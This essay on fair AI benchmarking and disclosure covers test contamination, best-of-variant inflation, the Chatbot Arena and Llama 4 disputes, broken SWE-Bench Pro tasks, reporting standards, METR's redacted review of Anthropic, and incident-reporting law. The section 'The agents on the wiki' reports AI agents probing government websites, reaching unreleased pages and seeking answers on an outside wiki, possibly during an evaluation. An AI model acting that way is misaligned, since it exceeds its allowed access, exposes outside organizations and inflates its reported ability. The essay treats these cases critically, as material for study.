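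OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different developers about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that the models could know only from training. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original correction or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

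A model's agreement with a benchmark's mistakes is another warning sign. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics to find items whose official answers were probably wrong. One leading reward model, a model that grades other models' answers, agreed with those answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It might have trained on the items, or its developer might have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

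A developer that unknowingly trains on a leaked test has been unlucky or careless. If it knows about the leak, or avoids checking for one, and still advertises the score, it deceives its customers. Test authors can make checking easier by putting a unique marker, called a "canary string", in their files so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them.

### Training for a known test

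A developer can exclude every test item from a model's training data and still train the model on thousands of very similar questions. *The Benchmark Trap* reports a suspicion that some developers have done this for SWE-bench. Lambert observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that the methods for raising scores are much clearer than those for creating meaningful tests of the best models.

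Practice is legitimate if the skill carries over beyond the test. A chatbot that has practised recognizing strokes in vague messages may well recognize more strokes, which would benefit patients. The hospital can check by testing the same skill with new questions in a different form. If one chatbot's score drops far more than its rivals' scores, it has probably learned the style of the old test. A developer that knows this and still presents the old score as evidence of general medical ability is misleading buyers.

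### The best of ten attempts

Any test score contains some luck, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Suppose a developer makes ten equally good variants of a chatbot, and each one's score has a standard error of 1.5 points. Some variants will score above their true level and others below it.

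If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the highest of ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true level:

1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points

The developer can therefore expect to advertise a score about 2.3 points too high without falsifying anything or improving the chatbot. A rival chatbot that was really two points better, but was tested only once, would on average appear slightly worse. The exaggeration is smaller if all ten variants answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set then raises every score and gives no variant an advantage.

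Testing the winning variant again on fresh questions reveals the exaggeration in its first score, because good luck in the first test does not make good luck in the second more likely. Picking the winner is legitimate, since developers have to choose somehow, and when the variants really differ, the winner will often be a better product. But it is deceptive to publish the winning score as if it came from a single attempt. An honest developer would report how many variants it tried and give the score from the second test.

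### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

This problem became a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, not counting ties.

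In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, or "battles", and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many variants privately and published only the results they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

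Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much selecting the best of several variants raises a model's score. Their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. They also entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

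Companies also received unequal amounts of Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Visitors supply these questions and votes for free, and a company can use them to train its next model. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the data had limited benefit on other tasks.

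Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than they expected.

#### The operator's reply

Arena's *Our response* rejects much of this. It points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and that this assumption was not based on real Arena scores. Arena calculates that the best of 50 variants would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, and that the error would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It adds that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, that any provider could test variants privately, and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

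Arena is right about the simulation, and the experiment with identical copies is a better basis for an estimate. The copies' scores had margins of about ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 10 points, and the highest score among ten equally good variants would be about 15 points too high (1.54 × 10). That is far less than 100 points, but it could still move a model past several competitors until enough new votes arrived.

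The two sides also disagree about open models' share of battles. Arena puts it at 40.9% and accuses the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. But the paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the 112% gain is stronger. ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model, so the experiment shows that training for this style of test can raise scores, but not how much any company gained on the live leaderboard.

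Fresh votes correct for luck but do not make access equal, because a rule that lets everyone submit as many variants as they like favors companies that can afford to build many.

#### What changed

In May 2025, LMArena (2025), later renamed Arena, published a policy that marked a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The site also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extended the mark, now called "preliminary", to every model tested anonymously before release. A company that wants a score listed before its model is public must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

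Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena has therefore done more to correct the winning variant's score than to disclose how many variants scored lower.

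### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for a model called Maverick. The version with that score, which Meta had labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Chatbot Arena did not specifically forbid customized models, but Meta had not said that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

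The customized version's success seems to have come partly from how it presented its answers. It fell from second to fifth place when the site adjusted for their length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the leaderboard's operators then added the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters.

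Anonymous critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test items. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Digital Watch's *Meta's AI benchmarking practices under scrutiny* reports that he blamed the model's uneven performance on differences in how cloud services had set it up. When The Verge asked about the customized version, Meta replied that it experimented with many variants.

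Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen the tests himself. However, Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

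The evidence therefore supports the charge that Meta switched models, but not the charge that it trained on the tests. Meta could say that the score was genuine and the label accurate. But developers reading the announcement would naturally assume that they could download the model that had earned second place, and a small label was not enough to correct the false impression Meta had created.

### Unequal test setups

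Two systems can answer the same questions under different conditions. A developer might give its own model an hour and a web browser, then compare the result with a quick answer from a rival model without web access. For programming agents, the conditions include the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses in September 2026 and found that the choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

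One remedy is to test every model under the same conditions, as the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. But this can put a model at a disadvantage if it works better with its developer's own software, and a buyer who will use that software has good reason to test the two together. The hospital could run both comparisons, one with equal time and tools and another with each developer's recommended setup, and record the cost of each. A developer may choose a favorable setup as long as it discloses the setup and does not credit the model alone with the result.

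The scoring must also treat every system equally. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of grading that treats "$5" and "5 dollars" as different answers. Automatic judges may also be biased. Arena's researchers found that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If the hospital used one of the competing models to grade the others, clinicians should also grade a sample of the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one.

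### Differences smaller than the noise

A leaderboard has to rank one system first even when the top systems are practically tied. If a hospital is comparing two chatbots whose scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. By the usual 95% standard, the hospital should not treat a gap of less than about 4.2 points as evidence that one chatbot is better. It can detect smaller differences by giving both chatbots the same questions and comparing them answer by answer, because hard questions then affect both equally.

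Faulty test items cause errors that adding more questions of the same kind will not remove. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers tests of whether a system can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. It warns that once the leading systems score within a point of one another, the few percent of labels that are wrong start to decide their ranking. The audit in *Jais 3* (2026) removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%, from 15 sets of Arabic test questions. The rate ranged from 0.6% in a test about culture to 18.2% in MedAraBench, a medical test that a hospital with Arabic-speaking patients might well have relied on.

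In extreme cases, a better score can mean more mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a test of how well models sort scanned documents, and that 35.2% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data. A model that scored 98.8% on it must have repeated most of the wrong labels.

#### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

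An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the test). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Some checks rejected correct solutions or required features that the instructions never mentioned. Others were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

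These faults can lower or raise scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70 points, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must come from broken tasks. The audit may also have missed some faults, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that overly lenient checks were the most common problem. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

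Using a faulty test in good faith is not dishonest. But a developer that knows about the faults should apply any correction to every system and rescore them all. Correcting only the items its own model got wrong raises its score while leaving its rivals' scores unchanged. A developer may truthfully report that its model came first by half a point, but it should add that the result was effectively a tie.

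### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, test data should be locked away, but researchers put it online and competed on it for years, and the field still made progress.

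Hardt's explanation, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that rankings hold up under conditions where scores do not. Besides the ImageNot experiment, he cites CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, on which popular models generally ranked in the same order as on the much larger ImageNet.

Differences in training can distort rankings of language models. Hardt compares the models to students, one of whom may have crammed more for the test. He proposes briefly training every model on the same relevant examples before testing it, so that all get the same preparation.

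There is some evidence that giving models comparable preparation before testing makes their rankings more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, differed considerably but agreed much better after this preparation. The method did not change rankings where they already agreed, and it did not need a separate set of training examples.

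Giving every model the same extra training before a test would remove one source of unfairness, because a small laboratory would no longer lose to a richer one just because it could not afford thousands of practice questions. But outsiders can give a model extra training only if its developer lets them, and preparing many large models costs money. The method also measures what models could do after equal preparation, whereas a hospital buying a finished chatbot needs to know which one works better now.

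A reliable ranking does not help people whom the test ignores. Hardt does not claim that it does, and he accepts the ethical objections to benchmarks. His evidence supports keeping shared tests to compare models, but the unfairness in who chooses the tests and who profits from them needs a different remedy.

### Secret or open test items

Keeping test items secret makes cheating and accidental contamination less likely. After its February audit, OpenAI called for more tests that experts write privately, though it acknowledged that these take a lot of resources. Secrecy still depends on the people who have access to the test material. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI had many of the solutions. A developer without such access may still see the questions when an evaluator sends them to a model running on the developer's computers.

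When a benchmark's questions are public, anyone can check them for mistakes. The outsider who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro needed no permission from its makers, and buyers can check whether the questions resemble their own work. If a hidden test marks correct answers as wrong, the developer that loses points cannot show this. But models can learn the answers to public questions, and mistakes in those questions may still go unreported for years.

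LMArena argued that constantly collecting new questions from real people makes contamination less likely. It is right that models are less likely to have trained on the exact questions, but Singh and colleagues found that a company that receives many past questions can still train for the kinds of answer that voters like.

For a decision as serious as the hospital's, the test questions should be secret from the developers but open to independent reviewers. The hospital could publish a few examples so that developers know what to expect, and let clinicians from another hospital check the rest. After replacing a question, it could publish the old one if the patient whose message it came from had agreed. Open tests remain better for research, where many people can correct them and no single score decides what patients will use.

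### Rules for a fair comparison

The invented hospital could send these rules to every developer before the test:

- The hospital will fix the questions, the scoring and the results that matter most before it sees any scores.
- Each developer must enter the version it is offering for sale and disclose how many variants it tried on similar tests.
- Every chatbot will get the same time, tools and number of attempts. The hospital will report any test with a developer's preferred setup separately.
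- Developers must disclose any training on the hospital's questions or close copies. The hospital will check with newly written ones.
- Clinicians will grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.
- The leading chatbot will take a second test on fresh questions, and the hospital will use that score.
- Any developer may challenge the scoring of its answers. If the hospital corrects a question, it will rescore every chatbot.
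- The hospital will report the uncertainty with every score and treat chatbots as tied if the test cannot separate them. It will then choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or how well they serve its smaller language groups.

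## Disclosing results

The hypothetical hospital group now has scores for several chatbots and must decide what to tell people about them. Patients want to know whether they can rely on the advice, the board wants to know what could go wrong, and other hospitals want to avoid repeating the work. Telling all of them that the chosen chatbot "passed a rigorous clinical safety test" could be accurate without helping any of them.

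### What a reader needs

The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state a test's purpose and the uses it should inform, then document the metrics, data and procedure. Without a stated purpose, a reader can't tell whether a score for advice on sore throats is relevant to advice on chest pain.

Readers need to know exactly which version of the chatbot was tested, because the developer may replace it a week later. They need to know the test setup, because a chatbot that could consult the hospital's guidelines during the test may do worse without them. They also need to know how many times the testers asked each question and how many variants the developer tried, since the developer may have submitted only the luckiest one. If a chatbot recognizes a stroke on some runs and misses it on others, reporting only its best run hides the danger.

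Failures are often the most useful part of a report, but researchers seldom publish them in full. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. It gives the example of one of the gender-recognition programs described earlier, which was 90% accurate overall but misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If testers publish the result for every item, outsiders can look for similar patterns that the testers didn't think to check. The hospital can't publish its patients' messages, but for each one it could list the type of complaint, the language, the right level of care and what the chatbot advised.

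A report should also include the uncertainty of each score, who paid for the test, and who supplied the data. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR disclosed this. A reader told only that the model had been "independently evaluated" would have assumed that METR did more of the testing itself.

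Omissions are the hardest thing for readers to discover on their own, so the hospital should list any tests it planned but dropped, any it stopped early, and any results it is withholding.

### A reporting standard, item by item

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned requirements like these into a checklist for system cards, with 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on the drafts.

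| Group | What the system card should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 criteria) | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of items; the answer format and scoring method; how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For automatic graders: which model did the grading, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
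| Getting the best from the model (3) | The exact version; which safeguards were active; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| The model's performance (3) | Typical figures such as the average and the maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored and what encouraged them to try hard. If nobody did: why not, and what the testers used instead |
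| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have proved it wrong; predictions of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

The criterion about which scores would matter is probably the most demanding. One sample answer in STREAM describes a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The testers declare in advance that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would show only that they need to test further, not that the model has the skill. Setting the threshold in advance matters because testers who choose it after seeing the score can make almost any score look reassuring.

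The criterion about safeguards prevents another false comfort. A low score may only show that the safety filters were on.

Under the last group, a developer has to disclose how much time its staff had to consider the results before the launch. If the results arrived the night before, readers can infer that the staff probably didn't consider them carefully.

A developer gets one point, half a point or no points for each criterion, and only information in the system card itself counts. For example, a comparison with human experts that appears in someone else's paper earns no credit. The restriction makes sense because few readers will track down several documents to interpret a single result.

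STREAM grades how well developers report their tests, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it candidly and earn full marks. This design is sensible because the description lets readers see that the test was poor, but a marketing department might present the marks as a safety rating. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Several of them work for METR and SecureBio, whose services would be in greater demand if developers adopted the standard. This conflict of interest matters less than it would if they were judging a model, because anyone can read the criteria and decide whether they are reasonable.

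### What system cards contain

Many system cards fall short of this standard. McCaslin and colleagues complain that they often leave out basic details of method. In its card for o3, OpenAI reported results on a published laboratory test that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need a full description before they can compare the score with anyone else's. In its card for Claude 4, Anthropic described its own controlled trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Such a trial is valuable, but less so if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

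In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed (2025) and two colleagues compared these two cards and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard Reed helped write. They chose the three because their documentation was among the most detailed, but they still argue that the field would benefit if developers shared more details with more reviewers. Because of this selection, the comparison can't show what other reports are like.

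The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more companies. It scores them on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had revised the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. If IBM could disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, commercial pressure can't fully explain a score of 14.

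Detail invites criticism, which gives companies a reason to publish less. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Nobody could have made those objections to a report that gave only the conclusion. Journalists and buyers who punish a company for a visible weakness should at least ask what its less forthcoming rivals would have revealed if they had published as much detail.

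### Which reasons for withholding survive scrutiny

Some information from tests of AI systems should not be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from biological tests into three tiers. Companies can publish their main findings, their method of analysis, scores on public benchmarks and the limitations of the study. They share complete threat scenarios and detailed methods only within trusted networks, and disclose a model's specific vulnerabilities only in private. The right tier may depend on the result, presumably because the details of a test are less useful to a criminal if the model failed it.

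There are five common grounds for withholding something, and they last for different lengths of time.

| Ground | What it can cover | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Questions, answers and methods that would help someone do serious harm | As long as they remain dangerous, which may be indefinitely |
| Privacy | Patients' words, testers' names, figures for very small groups | Permanently, unless the person agrees |
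| Security | Details of a weakness that attackers could exploit | Until the owner fixes it, with a deadline |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and unreleased products | Until competitors could no longer profit much, with a fixed date |
| Keeping a test usable | The questions and the answer key | Until the testers retire the test |

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold details, but usually only a few of them. STREAM includes a sample question about modifying a dangerous microbe, with the microbe's name and about 600 words of procedure removed. Readers can still see the type of task, the length of the answer and that the question was of about average difficulty. If a developer has to omit something that STREAM requires, it loses no points if it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the system card. Readers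 still have to trust that body, but unlike the developer, it isn't selling the model.

Trade secrecy is the justification for withholding results that companies can most easily abuse, because they can call almost anything commercially sensitive, especially bad news. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The data was commercially sensitive, but a trade secret should be something a rival could copy to its advantage, which a drug's side effects are not.

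None of the five grounds justifies hiding that a test took place or how the system did overall, except for a short delay while someone fixes a dangerous flaw. The hypothetical hospital could therefore keep its questions secret for next year's test, but that would not justify withholding the number of emergencies the chatbot missed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026, shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. If each model helps to build the next one, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them.

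According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR worked from the company's records and explanations of them from its staff.

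Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. A reader who saw only "1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)" would have thought the question more settled than METR did, so METR was right to publish the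 other estimates too.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but considered this very uncertain. It also distinguished the company's pace from that of its employees. An engineer who finishes the code in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work.

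#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic alone decided what to redact. METR says the redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than extra computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, was holding Anthropic back. Whether the acceleration will continue depends largely on whether this finding is correct, but the public can't see the analysis behind it.

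Before starting, METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR put a summary of the redactions at the top of the report, described some of them where they occurred, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, and told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

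METR's earlier report on four AI companies states more briefly that the companies had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. If evaluators include such a statement every time, readers will notice when one is missing.

A redaction summary doesn't cover checks that are dropped before they reach a conclusion. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR mentioned it.

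#### Whether the redactions were justified

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping competitors speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

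McCandlish gave two reasons for withholding the method, safety and commercial value, which should be judged separately. If rapid progress is dangerous, a method for speeding it up is hazardous information, and publishing it to prove that the danger exists would be self-defeating. But the method is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. The company made the decision alone while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

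A government institute with secure rooms could act as a second reader, examining the full evidence and reporting whether the redactions were necessary and whether METR's conclusions followed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would bypass the company's veto, though a congressional committee might leak it. Anthropic could also set a date for lifting each redaction. An estimate of its algorithmic progress in October 2026 will be of little use to a competitor in a few years, but historians and regulators would still learn from it.

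### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. Anthropic still considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

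METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it judges that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

If the right figure was 1.97, the public sentence was true, but hardly anyone who read it would have guessed 1.97. Similarly, a patient who always leaves a little wine in the bottle isn't lying when he tells his doctor that he drinks less than a bottle a day. But as the philosopher Paul Grice explained, listeners assume that a speaker is giving them as much information as they need, so they take "less than a bottle" to mean comfortably less. A speaker who knows this can mislead listeners with a true sentence, which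 leaves them no better off than a lie would.

The sentence also omits Anthropic's doubt, which is arguably a worse fault. In private, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, but in public it stated flatly that the factor did not. A summary has to round numbers and leave things out, and Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But "about 2, probably a little less" would have been just as short and would not have helped a competitor.

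One way to check a public statement is to ask whether its readers would learn anything important from the private version. If they would, the statement needs to change. The invented hospital might announce that no patient came to harm during its pilot. If that was because nurses kept correcting the chatbot's advice, the announcement should say so.

### The agents on the wiki

A tester can also leave people with a false picture by telling them too late. Between March and September 2026, AI agents reportedly belonging to OpenAI probed the websites of the Australian government and other organizations. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours in late September examining the public traces for the company Asymmetric Security. Their report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), found that the agents had reached unfinished versions of several websites that were not meant for visitors. As far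 as the investigators know, the data the agents retrieved there was already public.

Some of the agents had left messages on a wiki run by an outside group. In one message, dated June 21, an agent asked for Australian health statistics and ways to retrieve them. An administrator later deleted it, but a copy survived. Majid and colleagues published their findings on October 1, more than three months after the message. Transluce had already reported another of the agents' attempts, against a US Department of Education database.

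These dates show when the agents acted but not when OpenAI found out, which we would need to know to judge whether it disclosed late. If OpenAI knew in June and waited until outsiders found the traces, it left the affected organizations exposed for the whole summer, whereas if it had noticed nothing, its monitoring failed. OpenAI's internal records could show which happened, and a good incident report would start with the date an employee first knew.

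It is also uncertain whether the agents were being tested. Majid and colleagues infer from the searches that the agents were researching public health and other statistics, "possibly as part of an evaluation." The organizations deserved to know either way, but if it was an evaluation, the incident also matters to anyone who relies on the scores. An agent that gets its answers from a wiki has not shown that it can find them itself, so a system card that reported its success without mentioning the wiki could overstate its ability.

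The case also shows why notice should come early. Some traces had vanished or become inaccessible by the time the investigators looked, so the investigators could not rule out from public information that the agents had reached sensitive data. An organization that is told within a day can check its own logs before it deletes them, which it might do routinely after a few months.

### Who should hear first

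If a test reveals a flaw in somebody else's system, the tester should normally tell the owner first, because only the owner can fix it. Announcing the flaw publicly right away would also inform attackers. The wait before publication needs a limit, however. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

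The people endangered by the flaw should be told next, before it is repaired if they can protect themselves in the meantime. Suppose a red-teamer at the hypothetical hospital discovers that the chatbot can open other patients' records because of a mistake in records software that many hospitals use. The hospital should disconnect the chatbot and call the software company the same day. The company should then warn its other customers, who can disconnect their own systems without knowing exactly how the flaw works. If the tester saw a real patient's record, the hospital may also have to notify that patient, and US health-privacy law allows at most 60 days after a breach is discovered.

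If a test causes damage, the tester must alert the victims without waiting for a full investigation. A short message saying when it happened and which systems were involved is enough for them to start looking. Warning them early matters more than the embarrassment of having to correct the message later.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report when they release such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how far third-party evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information that affects security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason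 for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. California's legislators therefore recognized that a true statement can mislead. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a larger developer. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which according to Chan and Huamani was preparing what could be the biggest initial public offering ever. The company would still want to avoid a public finding that it misled people.

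Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so an agent that got into a government website and hurt nobody would probably not count. Even if it did, the reporting duty doesn't include telling the website's owner.

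In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, this could far exceed California's penalty. But under the European rules, most test results go to officials rather than the public. A developer must publish a summary of its training content, but provides its technical documentation, including test results, to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Those that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each such model, and publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the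 risk.

Officials can see things that would be dangerous to publish, so a confidential report is sometimes the right solution. But it doesn't help the hospital choose a chatbot, and it gives outside researchers nothing to criticize. The Californian approach serves them better but leaves a gap, because the public report is due when a developer releases a model to others. Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, by default every three months, and the public doesn't see these summaries. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR added the unreleased models.

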